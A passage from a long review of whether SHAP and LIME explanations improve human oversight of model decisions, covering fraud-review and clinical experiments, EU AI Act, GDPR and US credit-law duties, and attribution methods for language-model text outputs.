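| Past cases (marginal) | 0.76 (0.53–1.09) | 1.11 (0.87–1.42) |
| Past cases, each feature drawn separately | 1.19 (0.81–1.74) | 1.20 (0.92–1.56) |
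| Similar past cases (conditional) | 0.99 (0.68–1.44) | 1.58 (1.23–2.02) |
| Altered cases with a different output | 1.02 (0.69–1.50) | 1.55 (1.20–2.00) |
| Past cases with outputs in a chosen range | 0.79 (0.54–1.15) | 1.30 (1.02–1.65) |

No version reliably changed accuracy. Four of the ratios are above 1 and four are below, and every interval includes 1, which is roughly what we would expect by chance if no version had any effect. The typical review took between 0% and 16% longer with an explanation than without one.

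All eight confidence ratios are above 1. The three largest, between about 1.5 and 1.6, are too large to plausibly be due to chance, even accounting for the study's eight versions. The fourth largest, at 1.30, is borderline. If 40% of ratings were "strong" without an explanation, a ratio of 1.58 would raise that to about 51%.

The accuracy intervals are wide, though. With the same 75% baseline, the interval runs from 71% to 84% for the most accurate version and from 61% to 77% for the least accurate. A fraud team would care a lot about a gain of nine points or a loss of fourteen. So the study is good evidence that SHAP does not produce large, dependable gains, but weaker evidence that it makes no difference.

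Oliveira e Silva and colleagues conclude that the risk of automation bias is severe. This seems plausible but goes somewhat beyond their results, because they infer the bias from the gap between confidence and accuracy and do not compare how often people accepted wrong outputs with and without an explanation. Participants did much worse when the model's score was further from the truth (an odds ratio of 0.19). They may have accepted the model's mistakes, but some cases may have been hard for both the participants and the model.

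The study also found that technical measures did not predict which explanations people found clear or which made them confident. This undermines developers' common practice of choosing the explanation that does best on such measures, for example on how quickly the model becomes less certain as the top-ranked features are removed. Participants found SHAP clearest when it sampled each absent feature separately, and they tended to find the version with a baseline of zeros confusing.

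Oliveira e Silva and colleagues note that their results come from tables of data and may not carry over to images or text. A controlled experiment also can't show how reviewers adapt over months, or how an organization's habits change. Only five participants were professionals, so it is hard to say much about professionals in particular, though these five were about 12% faster than the others on a typical case and no more accurate. Five of the seven authors work for Feedzai, a fraud-detection company, but this is a weak reason to doubt the main result, because such a company has no obvious motive to find that explanations fail to help.

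### What happened with professional analysts

Two earlier experiments used only professional fraud analysts and reached partly conflicting conclusions. In the 2021 experiment by Jesus and colleagues, three analysts reviewed real payments, half of them fraudulent. They were right 62.0% of the time with the payment data alone, but only 51.0% of the time when they also saw the model's score, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Adding an explanation raised accuracy again, to 58.6% with LIME, 59.7% with SHAP and 56.5% with TreeInterpreter, another attribution method for tree models.

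The improvement from adding explanations to the score was not statistically significant, with 200 reviews for the score alone and 300 for each explanation method. Analysts took 59.5 seconds per payment with the data alone, 44.6 with the score, and between 43 and 50 with an explanation. They liked LIME least, perhaps because its explanations were repetitive. The same feature appeared in 89.7% of them, and only 34 of the model's 111 features appeared across all the cases.

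Amarasinghe and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the same three analysts and new payments. They used the actual fraud rate of about 15%, allowed analysts to escalate a payment, and raised the number of reviews to 500 per condition. They also added two placebo explanations, one listing random features and the other listing irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp.

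Their main measure was the share of possible revenue the merchant lost through wrong decisions. A missed fraud counted as a loss of three times the payment's value, and a wrongful rejection as a loss of 0.8 times its value.

| What analysts saw | Revenue lost | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Seconds per payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 79.2 |
| Data and model's score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 51.3 |
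| Score and SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 67.3 |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 65.6 |
| Score and LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 57.7 |
| Score and random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 56.3 |
| Score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 62.2 |

This time the model's score helped, saving almost 30 seconds per payment and significantly raising accuracy. None of the explanations significantly improved on the score alone by any measure of decision quality, and SHAP and TreeInterpreter made the analysts significantly slower. Random features did about as well as real attribution scores.

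The table also shows why accuracy is a poor target. Only 15% of the payments were fraudulent, so an analyst who approved everything would have been right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts in any row. Analysts using LIME had the highest accuracy but lost the most revenue. Analysts caught about 49% of frauds with the score alone and about 39% with any of the three real methods. This difference is worrying, but each condition had only about 75 frauds, so it could easily be due to chance.

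Confidence again did not track performance. Analysts said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone, 27% with SHAP and 36% with LIME. But they escalated about as many payments as before, so the extra confidence did not noticeably change what they did. This is some reason not to treat a rise in confidence as proof of harm.

The analysts in this experiment went through the conditions in a fixed order, with SHAP as the first explanation and the placebos last, so practice could account for some of the differences in speed. Three analysts are also a small sample, however many payments they review. And the three fraud-review experiments are not fully independent, because Sérgio Jesus and Pedro Bizarro of Feedzai co-authored all three studies.

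### Following the model when it is wrong

A reviewer is most useful when the model is wrong, so an explanation that helps only when the model is right has limited value. Bansal and colleagues tested this with 1,626 people on three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, judging whether book reviews were positive, and answering logic questions from a law school admission test. They picked cases where the AI was about as accurate as the people, so that each could correct the other. On the review tasks, the AI's explanation highlighted influential words.

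People working with the AI did better on every task than people or the AI alone. But adding explanations did not significantly improve results over showing only the AI's confidence. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right, so the gains when it was right and the losses when it was wrong roughly cancelled out. Explaining the second-best answer as well when the AI was unsure did not significantly improve the results.

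Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested hospital clinicians in 13 American states on written cases, using a deliberately biased model for some of them. Clinicians were 4.4 points more accurate when they saw a standard model's predictions with explanations than when they worked unaided. According to Patient Safety Learning's summary (2023), accuracy fell by 11.3 points when the predictions were biased, and explanations did not reverse the drop. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* says that the explanations explicitly highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. This is probably the most discouraging result for high-risk review, because trained professionals were shown evidence of the fault.

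Some studies that report a benefit did not test wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only cases where the advice was correct, so anything that made clinicians follow it more often would have looked like an improvement. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* is more encouraging. It studied people without medical training reading radiology reports, and explanations sometimes led them to the right answer when both they and the AI had started out wrong. Seeing why the AI had reached its answer seems to have made them reconsider their own.

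For doctors reading scans, the prediction itself may provide most of the benefit. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% with a heatmap added, but the gain from the heatmap was not statistically significant.

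*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. Whether the AI came with an explanation made no significant difference. However, the effects varied enormously between experiments and the analysis grouped many kinds of explanation together, so some kinds may still help.

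It did matter who was better at the task to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same interface for several tasks. On bird photographs, people scored 81% alone, the AI scored 73%, and together they reached 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% and the AI 73%, but together they reached only 69%. This is probably because people who know a subject well can also tell when to overrule the AI.

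Work from 2026 has mostly added to this picture without changing it. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured reliance on right and wrong advice separately. Explanations and other aids improved people's reliance in seven experiments, worsened it in five and had no clear effect in six. Novices took part in 20 of the 22, so the review provides limited evidence about trained reviewers. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people saw predictions about census and student data, some with written explanations. Neutral and mildly persuasive explanations made people rely on the predictions more, but no explanation significantly changed their accuracy.

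In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2026) had 52 people diagnose invented creatures from images with the help of an AI that was wrong on 12 of 40 cases. About half were told that the disease was life-threatening and stood to lose a larger bonus. They spent longer on each case than the others but accepted more of the wrong advice. The study was small and did not show participants any explanations, but it suggests that laboratory studies without real stakes could understate overreliance, and that telling reviewers to try harder may not fix it.

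### When an explanation adds something

*Explanations are a Means to an End* uses decision theory to explain why a chart of attribution scores would help with some tasks and not with others. In decision theory, the value of a piece of information is how much it improves the best decision someone could make.

An ideal reasoner who sees every feature of a case and knows exactly how the features relate to the truth would gain nothing from the model's output, because it is computed from those features. An explanation would not help either, because it is computed from the features and the output. So an explanation can help a person only if the person misses some of the information in the features. It is reasonable to assume that people do, but how much they miss varies from task to task.

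To measure this, let A be the decisions people make without the explanation, and let Z be the explanation. Let R be the best average result that an ideal reasoner could reach from a given set of information. Then the value of what the explanation directly adds to the person's own judgment is

$$R_{A \cup Z} - R_A$$

For example, suppose that 60 of 100 alerts are fraudulent. The device has the longest bar in the chart for 40 alerts. Of those 40, 10 are fraudulent, as are 50 of the other 60. A reviewer who knew only the overall rate would hold every alert and be right 60 times. A reviewer who also knew the fraud rate in each group, and could see which bar was longest, would release the 40 where the device's bar was longest and hold the rest, and would be right 30 + 50 = 80 times. The chart therefore seems to add 20 correct decisions.

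But how much the chart adds depends on the reviewer. If a novice's decisions without the chart are no better than guesses, R_A is 60 and the chart can add the full 20. If an experienced analyst has already learned to release the same 40 alerts from the device record, R_A is 80 and the chart adds nothing.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* applies this to two earlier experiments. In one, people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews, and LIME heatmaps, which highlight influential words, raised their accuracy by about 10 points (95% interval 7 to 13). In the other, by Bansal and colleagues, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and the explanations changed their accuracy by between −2 and +1 points.

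According to the analysis, the explanations could add a lot in deception detection because people are bad at it. Their unaided decisions captured only about a fifth of what the text could have revealed. Almost anyone can tell whether a beer review is positive, so highlighting the word "delicious" adds little. The analysis could have predicted the disappointing result from a small sample of people working without explanations.

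This account seems right but incomplete. Heatmaps that highlighted random words also raised accuracy on deceptive reviews, by about 7 points, and the intervals for real and random heatmaps overlap. So the content of LIME's explanations may account for only a small part of the gain. Perhaps any heatmap made people more willing to follow the AI. Bansal and colleagues list an experiment on deceptive reviews in which people scored 51.1% alone, the AI 87.0%, and the two together 74.6%. When the AI is that much more accurate than people, deferring to it more improves accuracy even if nobody's understanding improves, but the same deference would be harmful if the AI were biased.

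Similar past cases might add more than attribution scores do, because they can bring in information from outside the case. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes earlier experiments with income data and short biographies in which people saw either highlighted features or similar examples. Only the examples improved overall performance. In a medical demonstration in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, examples also carried more information about the right decision than LIME or SHAP did. However, examples did slightly worse than LIME heatmaps on deceptive reviews.

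Chen, Luo and Sra argue that people weigh the effort of evaluating a suggestion against the benefit, and may accept it uncritically if the effort seems too great. On this view, an explanation reduces overreliance when it makes a mistake easier to find, as one that lays out the steps of a calculation might. A bar chart showing that the device, the amount and the network raised a fraud score leaves the reviewer with nearly all of the checking to do.

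### Looking for a fault across many cases

The clearest benefits come when people are instead deciding whether a model is any good. LIME's inventors ran an early test of this in 2016 with the wolf and husky classifier. They deliberately trained it badly, on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Then they showed ten of its predictions, including two mistakes, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Ten students trusted the model, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible factor in its predictions. After the students saw LIME's explanations of the same predictions, only three trusted the model and 25 mentioned snow.

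There was no control group, so some students might have noticed the snow on a second look anyway. The fault was also unusually easy to see, but a second experiment by the same team used a more realistic one. They trained two classifiers to tell posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. The first scored 94.0% on held-out posts from the original collection but only 57.3% on new web pages, because it relied on things like authors' names. The second, trained without many of those clues, scored 88.6% on the held-out posts and 69.0% on the new pages. Anyone choosing by held-out accuracy, the usual test, would have picked the worse classifier. Online workers with no training in machine learning were good at picking the better one after comparing explanations of a few posts. Other workers then improved the worse classifier by marking words it should ignore. Each improved version took just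 under 11 minutes of work in total, over three rounds.

The students and online workers could use explanations to find a fault when Jabbour and colleagues' clinicians could not, most likely because their tasks differed. The students and workers were judging the model, and they could see the same suspicious cue in case after case. The clinicians were trying to diagnose a patient. To use the explanation, they would have had to notice that it highlighted bone density, realize that this was irrelevant, and then discard a prediction that might still have been correct.

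Developers and auditors looking for a spurious cue have the best case for using SHAP and LIME, especially if they know the subject well enough to recognize the cue. A reviewer who is worse than the model at a task may also gain something, mainly by following the model's output more often. An experienced reviewer who already sees the features and the model's score has the least to gain from the attributions.

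Such reviewers may still have a use for the information behind the bars. In interviews with Amarasinghe and colleagues, the three analysts said the explanations had helped them find parts of a payment to look at. They wanted to know whether the highlighted records were accurate and how similar payments had turned out. They also suggested using the scores to put the most relevant records first on the screen, so that they wouldn't have to scan the whole transaction.

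## Do the scores satisfy the law on oversight and explanation?

Attribution scores can help a firm meet its legal duties, but they will rarely be enough by themselves. European law requires firms to enable reviewers to oversee high-risk systems, and also to explain certain decisions to the people they affect. These duties are easy to confuse, but a reviewer and a refused applicant need different information, so a chart that suits one may be of little use to the other.

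### Which systems the AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses "high-risk" in a narrower sense than usual. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that a system can qualify either by being, or being part of, a regulated product that needs an outside safety assessment, or by having a use listed in Annex III of the Act.

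Credit scoring is on the high-risk list, but a Bank of Finland presentation notes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. The model that held the payment is therefore probably not high-risk in law, even though a wrongful hold can do harm. The law firm William Fry reads the exception as covering systems whose primary intended purpose is fraud detection, so a company that also used its fraud scores to decide who gets credit might lose the exception.

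Other fraud alerts do count as high-risk. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page gives the example of a system that flags applications for sickness benefit as possibly fraudulent. A case handler investigates each flagged application, but the Commission still treats the system as high-risk because a flag can delay or suspend someone's benefits.

A credit case is a better test of the law than the held payment. Suppose a lender uses the fraud model's formula but replaces the unfamiliar device with a short credit history, the large amount with high debts, and the foreign network with a recent change of address. The lender refuses anyone who scores 40 or above. An applicant with all three features scores 80, and her SHAP scores are 36 for the debts, 30 for the credit history and 4 for the move.

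### When the duties start

The Act's oversight duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, a date that older guidance still gives. In July 2026 the EU postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, they start on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III, including credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

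The Act will apply to systems already on the market before the start date only if their design changes significantly after it, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A bank that starts using a credit model in November 2027 and doesn't change its design could be exempt from these duties for years. Banks retrain credit models regularly, so their exemption may depend on whether retraining counts as a significant change.

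The start date is less clear for Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation. A consumer manual from Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025) gave it as 2 August 2026, and the July amendment did not postpone the chapter that contains Article 86. But the right exists only for high-risk systems, and the amendment did postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk. The exemption for existing systems also refers to the whole Act. These points suggest that a refused applicant can make little use of Article 86 before December 2027, though a court could disagree.

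### What overseers must be able to do

Article 13 binds the provider, the firm that develops a system. The text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page requires the system to be transparent enough for deployers, the firms that use it, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider's instructions must state the expected accuracy and the known risks. They must also describe, "where applicable", the system's ability to supply information that helps explain its output. That qualifier seems to allow a high-risk system that does not explain individual outputs.

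Article 14 covers human oversight. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a system must reach the deployer in a form that enables overseers to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. A SHAP chart bears on some of them more than others:

| Overseers must be able to | What a SHAP chart for one case adds | What else they need |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice anomalies | Little, although an odd feature that recurs over many cases may reveal a fault | Error rates for different kinds of case |
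| Remain aware of automation bias | Nothing, and it may make them more confident | Feedback on the wrong outputs they accepted |
| Interpret the output correctly | What drove the score, relative to a baseline | The baseline, the unit of the bars and the threshold |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | A shortlist of records to check | Facts from outside the model, and time to find them |
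| Intervene in the system or stop it | Nothing | A working way to stop it safely |

Neither article names SHAP or LIME. Article 14 mentions interpretation methods only as an example of what overseers might take into account, so a firm could instead use a readable model or let reviewers rerun the model with altered inputs.

Article 14's wording on automation bias is weak. Overseers must be able to "remain aware" of a possible tendency to rely too much on the output, and a firm could argue that a warning in a training course is enough. But the article also requires that people can oversee the system effectively, and in experiments, attribution scores tended to make reviewers more confident without making them more accurate. Article 14 does not prescribe a test of whether reviewers catch more of the model's mistakes when they have the scores, but a provider whose main oversight measure is a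 panel of SHAP scores would have a much stronger case if it had run one.

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's page on it. Software can't supply the authority, and a loan officer who has to justify every override to a manager but can accept any output without comment arguably lacks it, however good her charts are. Deployers must also tell people when a listed high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. A sensible firm would log the SHAP scores with their baseline and settings, because otherwise nobody could later reconstruct what the reviewer saw.

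### The right to an explanation under the GDPR

People affected by automated decisions already have rights under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which has applied since 2018. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. When a firm makes such a decision under a contract or with the person's consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to meaningful information about the logic involved.

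In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice made it harder for a firm to avoid these rules on "solely" automated decisions by adding a reviewer. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a bank a score for a customer, and the bank refused her a loan (C-634/21). The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. Otherwise, SCHUFA could have denied making a decision, and the bank could have said that it did not know how the score worked. The ruling concerned two separate companies and did not settle what happens when one firm both produces and reviews a score. But overreliance can also be a legal problem, because a firm whose reviewer accepts nearly every output has a poor argument that a human made the decision.

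In February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), the Court of Justice of the European Union described what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of the firm's automated credit assessment. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), Dun & Bradstreet must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used and how. It could also be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have led to a different result. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because that is neither concise nor intelligible. The judgment also requires an "easily accessible form", in a paragraph quoted by the legal blog datenschutz notizen.

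### Testing a SHAP chart against the Court's standard

Suppose the lender sends the refused applicant her SHAP chart and nothing else.

The chart shows reasonably well which data the lender used, since each of the three features has a bar. It would do worse for a real model with hundreds of features, because a readable chart would show only the longest bars. A list of 300 scores would be more complete but would probably fail for the same reason as the bare algorithm. The lender could avoid this problem by grouping related features, such as all records of late payments.

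The settings also matter because the explanation has to describe the procedure the lender applied. A lender that used a conditional baseline could tell an applicant that the model had used her postcode when it had used only a correlated variable. Explanations from a second model trained to imitate the one in use carry a similar risk.

The most important fact about how the lender used the data is that most of her points come from the combination of high debts and a short credit history. The chart doesn't show this or the threshold of 40.

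The scores are worst at showing what would have changed the result. An applicant who subtracts the 30 points attributed to her short credit history from her risk score of 80 gets 50, and concludes that the lender would have refused her anyway. But with a longer history she would have scored 26, and the lender would have accepted her.

A few sentences would help her more than the chart. The lender could say that it used her debts, credit history and address record, that it refuses applicants who score 40 or more, and that the combination of high debts and a short history added most of her points. It could add that she would have passed with lower debts (a score of 20) or a longer history (26), but that a longer time at her address would have left her at 76. With a larger model, SHAP could help the lender choose which features to mention, and the lender could then rerun the model with those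 features changed to see how the result would differ.

Lenders may object that such details are trade secrets. The Court of Justice has ruled that a firm making this objection must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. National law cannot bar access as a general rule whenever a trade secret is involved. The customer whose payment was held could ask for the same kind of explanation if a hold that makes someone's rent payment fail counts as an automated decision with significant effects. Calling its fraud rules secret would then not be enough for the firm to refuse.

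### When a person makes the final decision

Article 86 of the AI Act applies to decisions that a deployer bases on a high-risk system's output, even if the decision is not fully automated. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the person affected can ask for clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

SHAP is a poor fit for explaining a decision because the decision may differ from the model's output. Suppose another applicant has high debts and a recent move but a long credit history. He scores 26, which would normally pass, but the loan officer refuses him because his employer can't confirm that he works there. Even a SHAP chart that explained the 26 perfectly would not show why he was refused. The lender can explain the refusal only if the officer wrote down her reason.

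BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation, says that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. This requires more than an accurate account of the model, because the evidence that could overturn a decision is often a wrong record or a fact the model never received. An essay published by AlgoSoc questions how much the article will add, because it is limited to high-risk systems and is secondary to the GDPR right. Article 86 does apply only where EU law does not already provide the same right, but it could help people whose cases got a real human review, because the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions may not cover them.

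For consumer loans, another law fills much of that gap. The EU adopted its revised Consumer Credit Directive in 2023, and member states must apply its rules from 20 November 2026. Article 18 lets consumers ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data, even if a loan officer also takes part. The explanation must include the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. Consumers can also give their own view and ask the lender to review the decision. A SHAP chart might help explain the logic, but it contains no information about the risks.

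### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American law is narrower and suits attribution scores better. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, says that failing to reach a qualifying score is not a specific enough reason. The official commentary adds that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. The lender must name the actual reasons even if she can't see what they have to do with repaying a loan. It doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against her, so it can simply list "length of residence" as a reason.

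The commentary describes two acceptable methods for picking the reasons in scoring systems, though it doesn't require any particular method. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants or for those who only just passed. The reasons are the factors on which the applicant falls furthest short.

The commentary's two methods are very close to SHAP. A traditional scorecard adds up points for each factor, so the gap between an applicant's points for a factor and the average for that factor is exactly the factor's SHAP score with a marginal baseline. The two methods use different baselines.

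When features interact, the choice of comparison can change the main reason given for a refusal. When the refused woman is compared with an ordinary applicant, her debts get the largest score, 36 points. Another applicant also has high debts and a recent move, but has a long credit history and passed with 26 points, the highest passing score. Compared with that applicant, the woman differs only in her credit history, so it gets all 54 points of the difference and her debts get none. Both comparisons resemble ones that the commentary allows. A lender that lists every feature with a positive score against the ordinary applicant would also include the move, which made no difference to the refusal.

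The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the regulator responsible for these rules, said in a 2022 circular that a lender can't excuse vague reasons by saying its model is too complicated to understand. In a footnote, it warned that after-the-fact explanation methods only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. This warning applies to sampled scores and LIME, but it is a little unfair to exact SHAP, which doesn't approximate the output. The duty to give specific reasons is in the statute, so it would remain even if the Bureau withdrew the circular.

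### Can an attribution score be a legal reason?

Engineers tend to be optimistic about whether the scores satisfy the law. The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for developers, matches engineering practices to the parts of Article 13. It lists explainability techniques as contributing to transparent operation and directly providing information relevant to explaining the output. This modest claim seems right, as long as nobody completing a compliance form treats the techniques as sufficient.

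The strongest opposition comes from Sebastian Bordt, Michèle Finck, Eric Raidl and Ulrike von Luxburg, a group that includes a lawyer and machine-learning researchers. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), they argue that methods like SHAP and LIME cannot achieve the purpose of transparency laws. People usually demand an explanation when their interests conflict with those of the firm that gives it. Because the firm chooses among many defensible methods and settings, and there is no agreed correct answer to check the result against, it can pick the explanation that suits it.

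For example, a lender that does not want to discuss its reliance on credit history could use other people with short histories as the baseline for a refused applicant, which would reduce her credit history's score to 0. She would have no way of knowing that a different baseline would have produced a different score.

This argument is convincing for disputes between a firm and a customer. It is weaker for oversight inside the firm, where the reviewer and the employer mostly both want to avoid mistakes, though the employer may also want fast approvals. Regulators could limit the problem by fixing the baseline for each type of decision, or by requiring firms to disclose it and let an auditor rerun the model. If a firm tells an applicant that a longer credit history would have got her the loan, an auditor can check that claim by running the model once.

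Some of what the law requires isn't in the model. Selbst and Barocas argue that people who want to know whether a model's rules are justified also need to know how its developers made it, including what they chose to predict and which data they used. SHAP can attribute 30 points to a short credit history, but the lender still has to explain why it thinks a short history is a fair reason to refuse a loan.

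## What changes when the output is text from a language model?

SHAP and LIME can explain text from a language model, but only after someone has turned the text into a number. Different ways of doing this can give different scores for the same output.

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to read referral letters. One letter reads: "She has had back pain for six weeks. Since Monday both legs have felt weak. She works as a teacher." The model writes a short summary and recommends urgent care, and a nurse reviews the recommendation before anyone acts on it. The features are now pieces of the prompt, the text the model receives.

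### What someone has to choose

The first choice is how much text to treat as one feature, which affects the scores. A feature can be a token (a word or part of one), a sentence or a whole document. *TokenShapley*, a 2025 paper, gets a sentence's score by adding up the scores of its tokens, but scoring the sentence as a single feature can give a different result. Suppose a model recommends urgent care only if three particular words are all present, two in one sentence and one in another. If the words are the features, each word gets a SHAP score of ⅓, so the sentences' totals are ⅔ and ⅓. If the sentences are the features, each sentence gets ½.

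A developer must also choose whether to delete the removed piece, replace it with a blank marker or fill the gap with other words. This is the same baseline problem that arises with tables of data, but text makes it harder because a sentence with a piece missing may no longer make sense.

Finally, each altered prompt needs a number. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, compare several ways to get one. If the model reveals its probabilities, a developer can keep the original answer fixed and measure how likely the model would have been to write it from the altered prompt:

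$$v(S) = \frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{t=1}^{\ell} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, x_S)$$

Here x_S is the prompt with only the pieces in coalition S intact, the y's are the ℓ tokens of the original answer, and p is the model's probability for each token given the ones before it.

Averaging log-probability over the whole answer can hide a change in the words that matter. Suppose removing a sentence from the input halves the probability of the word "urgent" in a 100-token answer and changes nothing else. The log-probability of "urgent" falls by 0.69, but the average falls by only 0.007. A nurse deciding about urgency needs scores for the recommendation alone.

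Many commercial models return only text, so the developer must have the model answer each altered prompt and measure how similar each new answer is to the original answer. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that some similarity measures ranked the pieces of a prompt almost identically, but rankings based on probabilities clearly differed from the rest. The probability-based rankings performed well when the researchers removed the top-ranked text and measured how much the output changed. But when 88 machine-learning practitioners compared highlighted news articles, significantly more of them thought a similarity measure explained the summaries better. The survey recorded impressions, so it is weak evidence of which explanation was more faithful.

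Larger pieces take less computation to score, since a letter has far fewer sentences than words. Monteiro Paes and colleagues score the sentences first and then split only the most important ones into phrases. Their version of LIME might use ten altered prompts per piece, while standard LIME uses thousands in total. In all five of their comparisons, removing the text their version ranked highest changed the output more than removing the text ranked highest by the SHAP library's usual text method.

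### TokenSHAP, step by step

Horovicz and Goldshmidt (2024), in *TokenSHAP*, make one set of these choices for models that return only text:

1. Split the prompt into tokens and record the model's answer to the full prompt.
2. Make a set of shorter prompts, each missing one token, and add a random sample of prompts that are missing more.
3. Delete the missing tokens, join up what remains, and run the model on each shorter prompt.
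4. Measure how similar each new answer is to the original by comparing their words, with less weight on common words.
5. Score each token by taking the average similarity for prompts that include it and subtracting the average for prompts that don't. Then rescale the scores.

The last step doesn't quite compute Shapley values. If every subset of tokens is included, the difference between those averages is the Banzhaf value. Unlike SHAP values, Banzhaf values aren't guaranteed to add up to the difference between the output being explained and the baseline. If the only prompts used are those from step 2 that are missing a single token, the method ranks tokens in the same order as removing them one at a time.

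A bigger problem for the nurse is that TokenSHAP measures changes in wording, not meaning. Suppose the model's original answer is "Recommend urgent review of the spine". The answer "Recommend routine review of the spine" shares five of its six words, so the similarity is 0.83 if every word has equal weight. "A spinal specialist should see her today" makes the same recommendation as the original but shares no words with it, so the similarity is 0. An input sentence that changes the recommendation could therefore get a lower importance score than one that changes only the phrasing. *AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025), a related method for scoring an agent's tools, compares meanings instead of words, which should help with paraphrases.

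Horovicz and Goldshmidt tested TokenSHAP by inserting random words into prompts. On average, TokenSHAP scored the original words 0.033 higher than the inserted ones. The gap was 0.019 when a language model rated the words' importance and 0.017 when the scores were random. Random scores should produce a gap of about zero, so the test seems to have been noisy, and TokenSHAP's larger gap is only modest evidence that it works.

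Language models also usually pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can give different answers. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) shows that this breaks SHAP's guarantee that the scores add up. The guarantee requires each coalition's value to cancel out when it is added once and subtracted once, but two separate runs may give different values. Storing one answer per coalition and reusing it restores the guarantee and cuts the runs needed for ten features from 10,240 to 1,024. However, the paper notes that reusing answers can make the model look more predictable than it is. If the model recommends urgent care on only six runs out of ten, the nurse should know that before looking at any scores.

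### How replacement words change the scores

Filling gaps with plausible words avoids broken sentences, but the new words add meanings of their own. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (Lu, 2025) demonstrates this with the film review "plot is fun but confusing", which a small language model classifies as negative. The output here is a probability, so the only difficulty is choosing what to put in the gaps.

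To find out what "plot" contributes when "is fun but" is present and "confusing" is absent, SHAP needs a stand-in for "confusing". It also needs one for "plot" in the comparison sentence. Lu used another language model to suggest words that fit:

| With "plot" | Probability of negative | With a replacement | Probability of negative | Apparent effect of "plot" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plot is fun but brief | 3.5% | practice is fun but brief | 51.5% | −48.0 points |
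| plot is fun but vague | 71.1% | script is fun but vague | 82.0% | −10.9 points |

Both comparisons suggest that "plot" makes the review less negative, but in Lu's reference ranking it pushes towards negative more than any word except "confusing". The result for "confusing" also depends on which word replaces it. "Vague" has a similar meaning and leaves the review at 71.1% negative, so removing "confusing" seems to matter much less than when "brief" replaces it.

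Random replacements caused similar problems. Both approaches identified "confusing" and "fun" as the most influential words but often misranked "plot" and "but". The reference ranking is open to question, since Lu took candidate rankings from language researchers and chose between them with quantitative tests. Still, the probabilities show how much the result depends on the replacement word, which was never in the review.

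Lu's remedy gives less weight to a replacement word if that word alone makes the model confident in a label. This improved results on standard tests of faithfulness, but it changes only one side of each comparison, so the scores are no longer guaranteed to add up.

People can't easily spot a bad ranking by eye. On film reviews, the SHAP word rankings correlated only 0.10 to 0.23 with a researcher's ranking, while GPT-4's ranking correlated 0.71. Only one person did the human ranking, but the result suggests that highlighted words can look sensible without being the ones the model used.

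### What sentence scores tell the nurse

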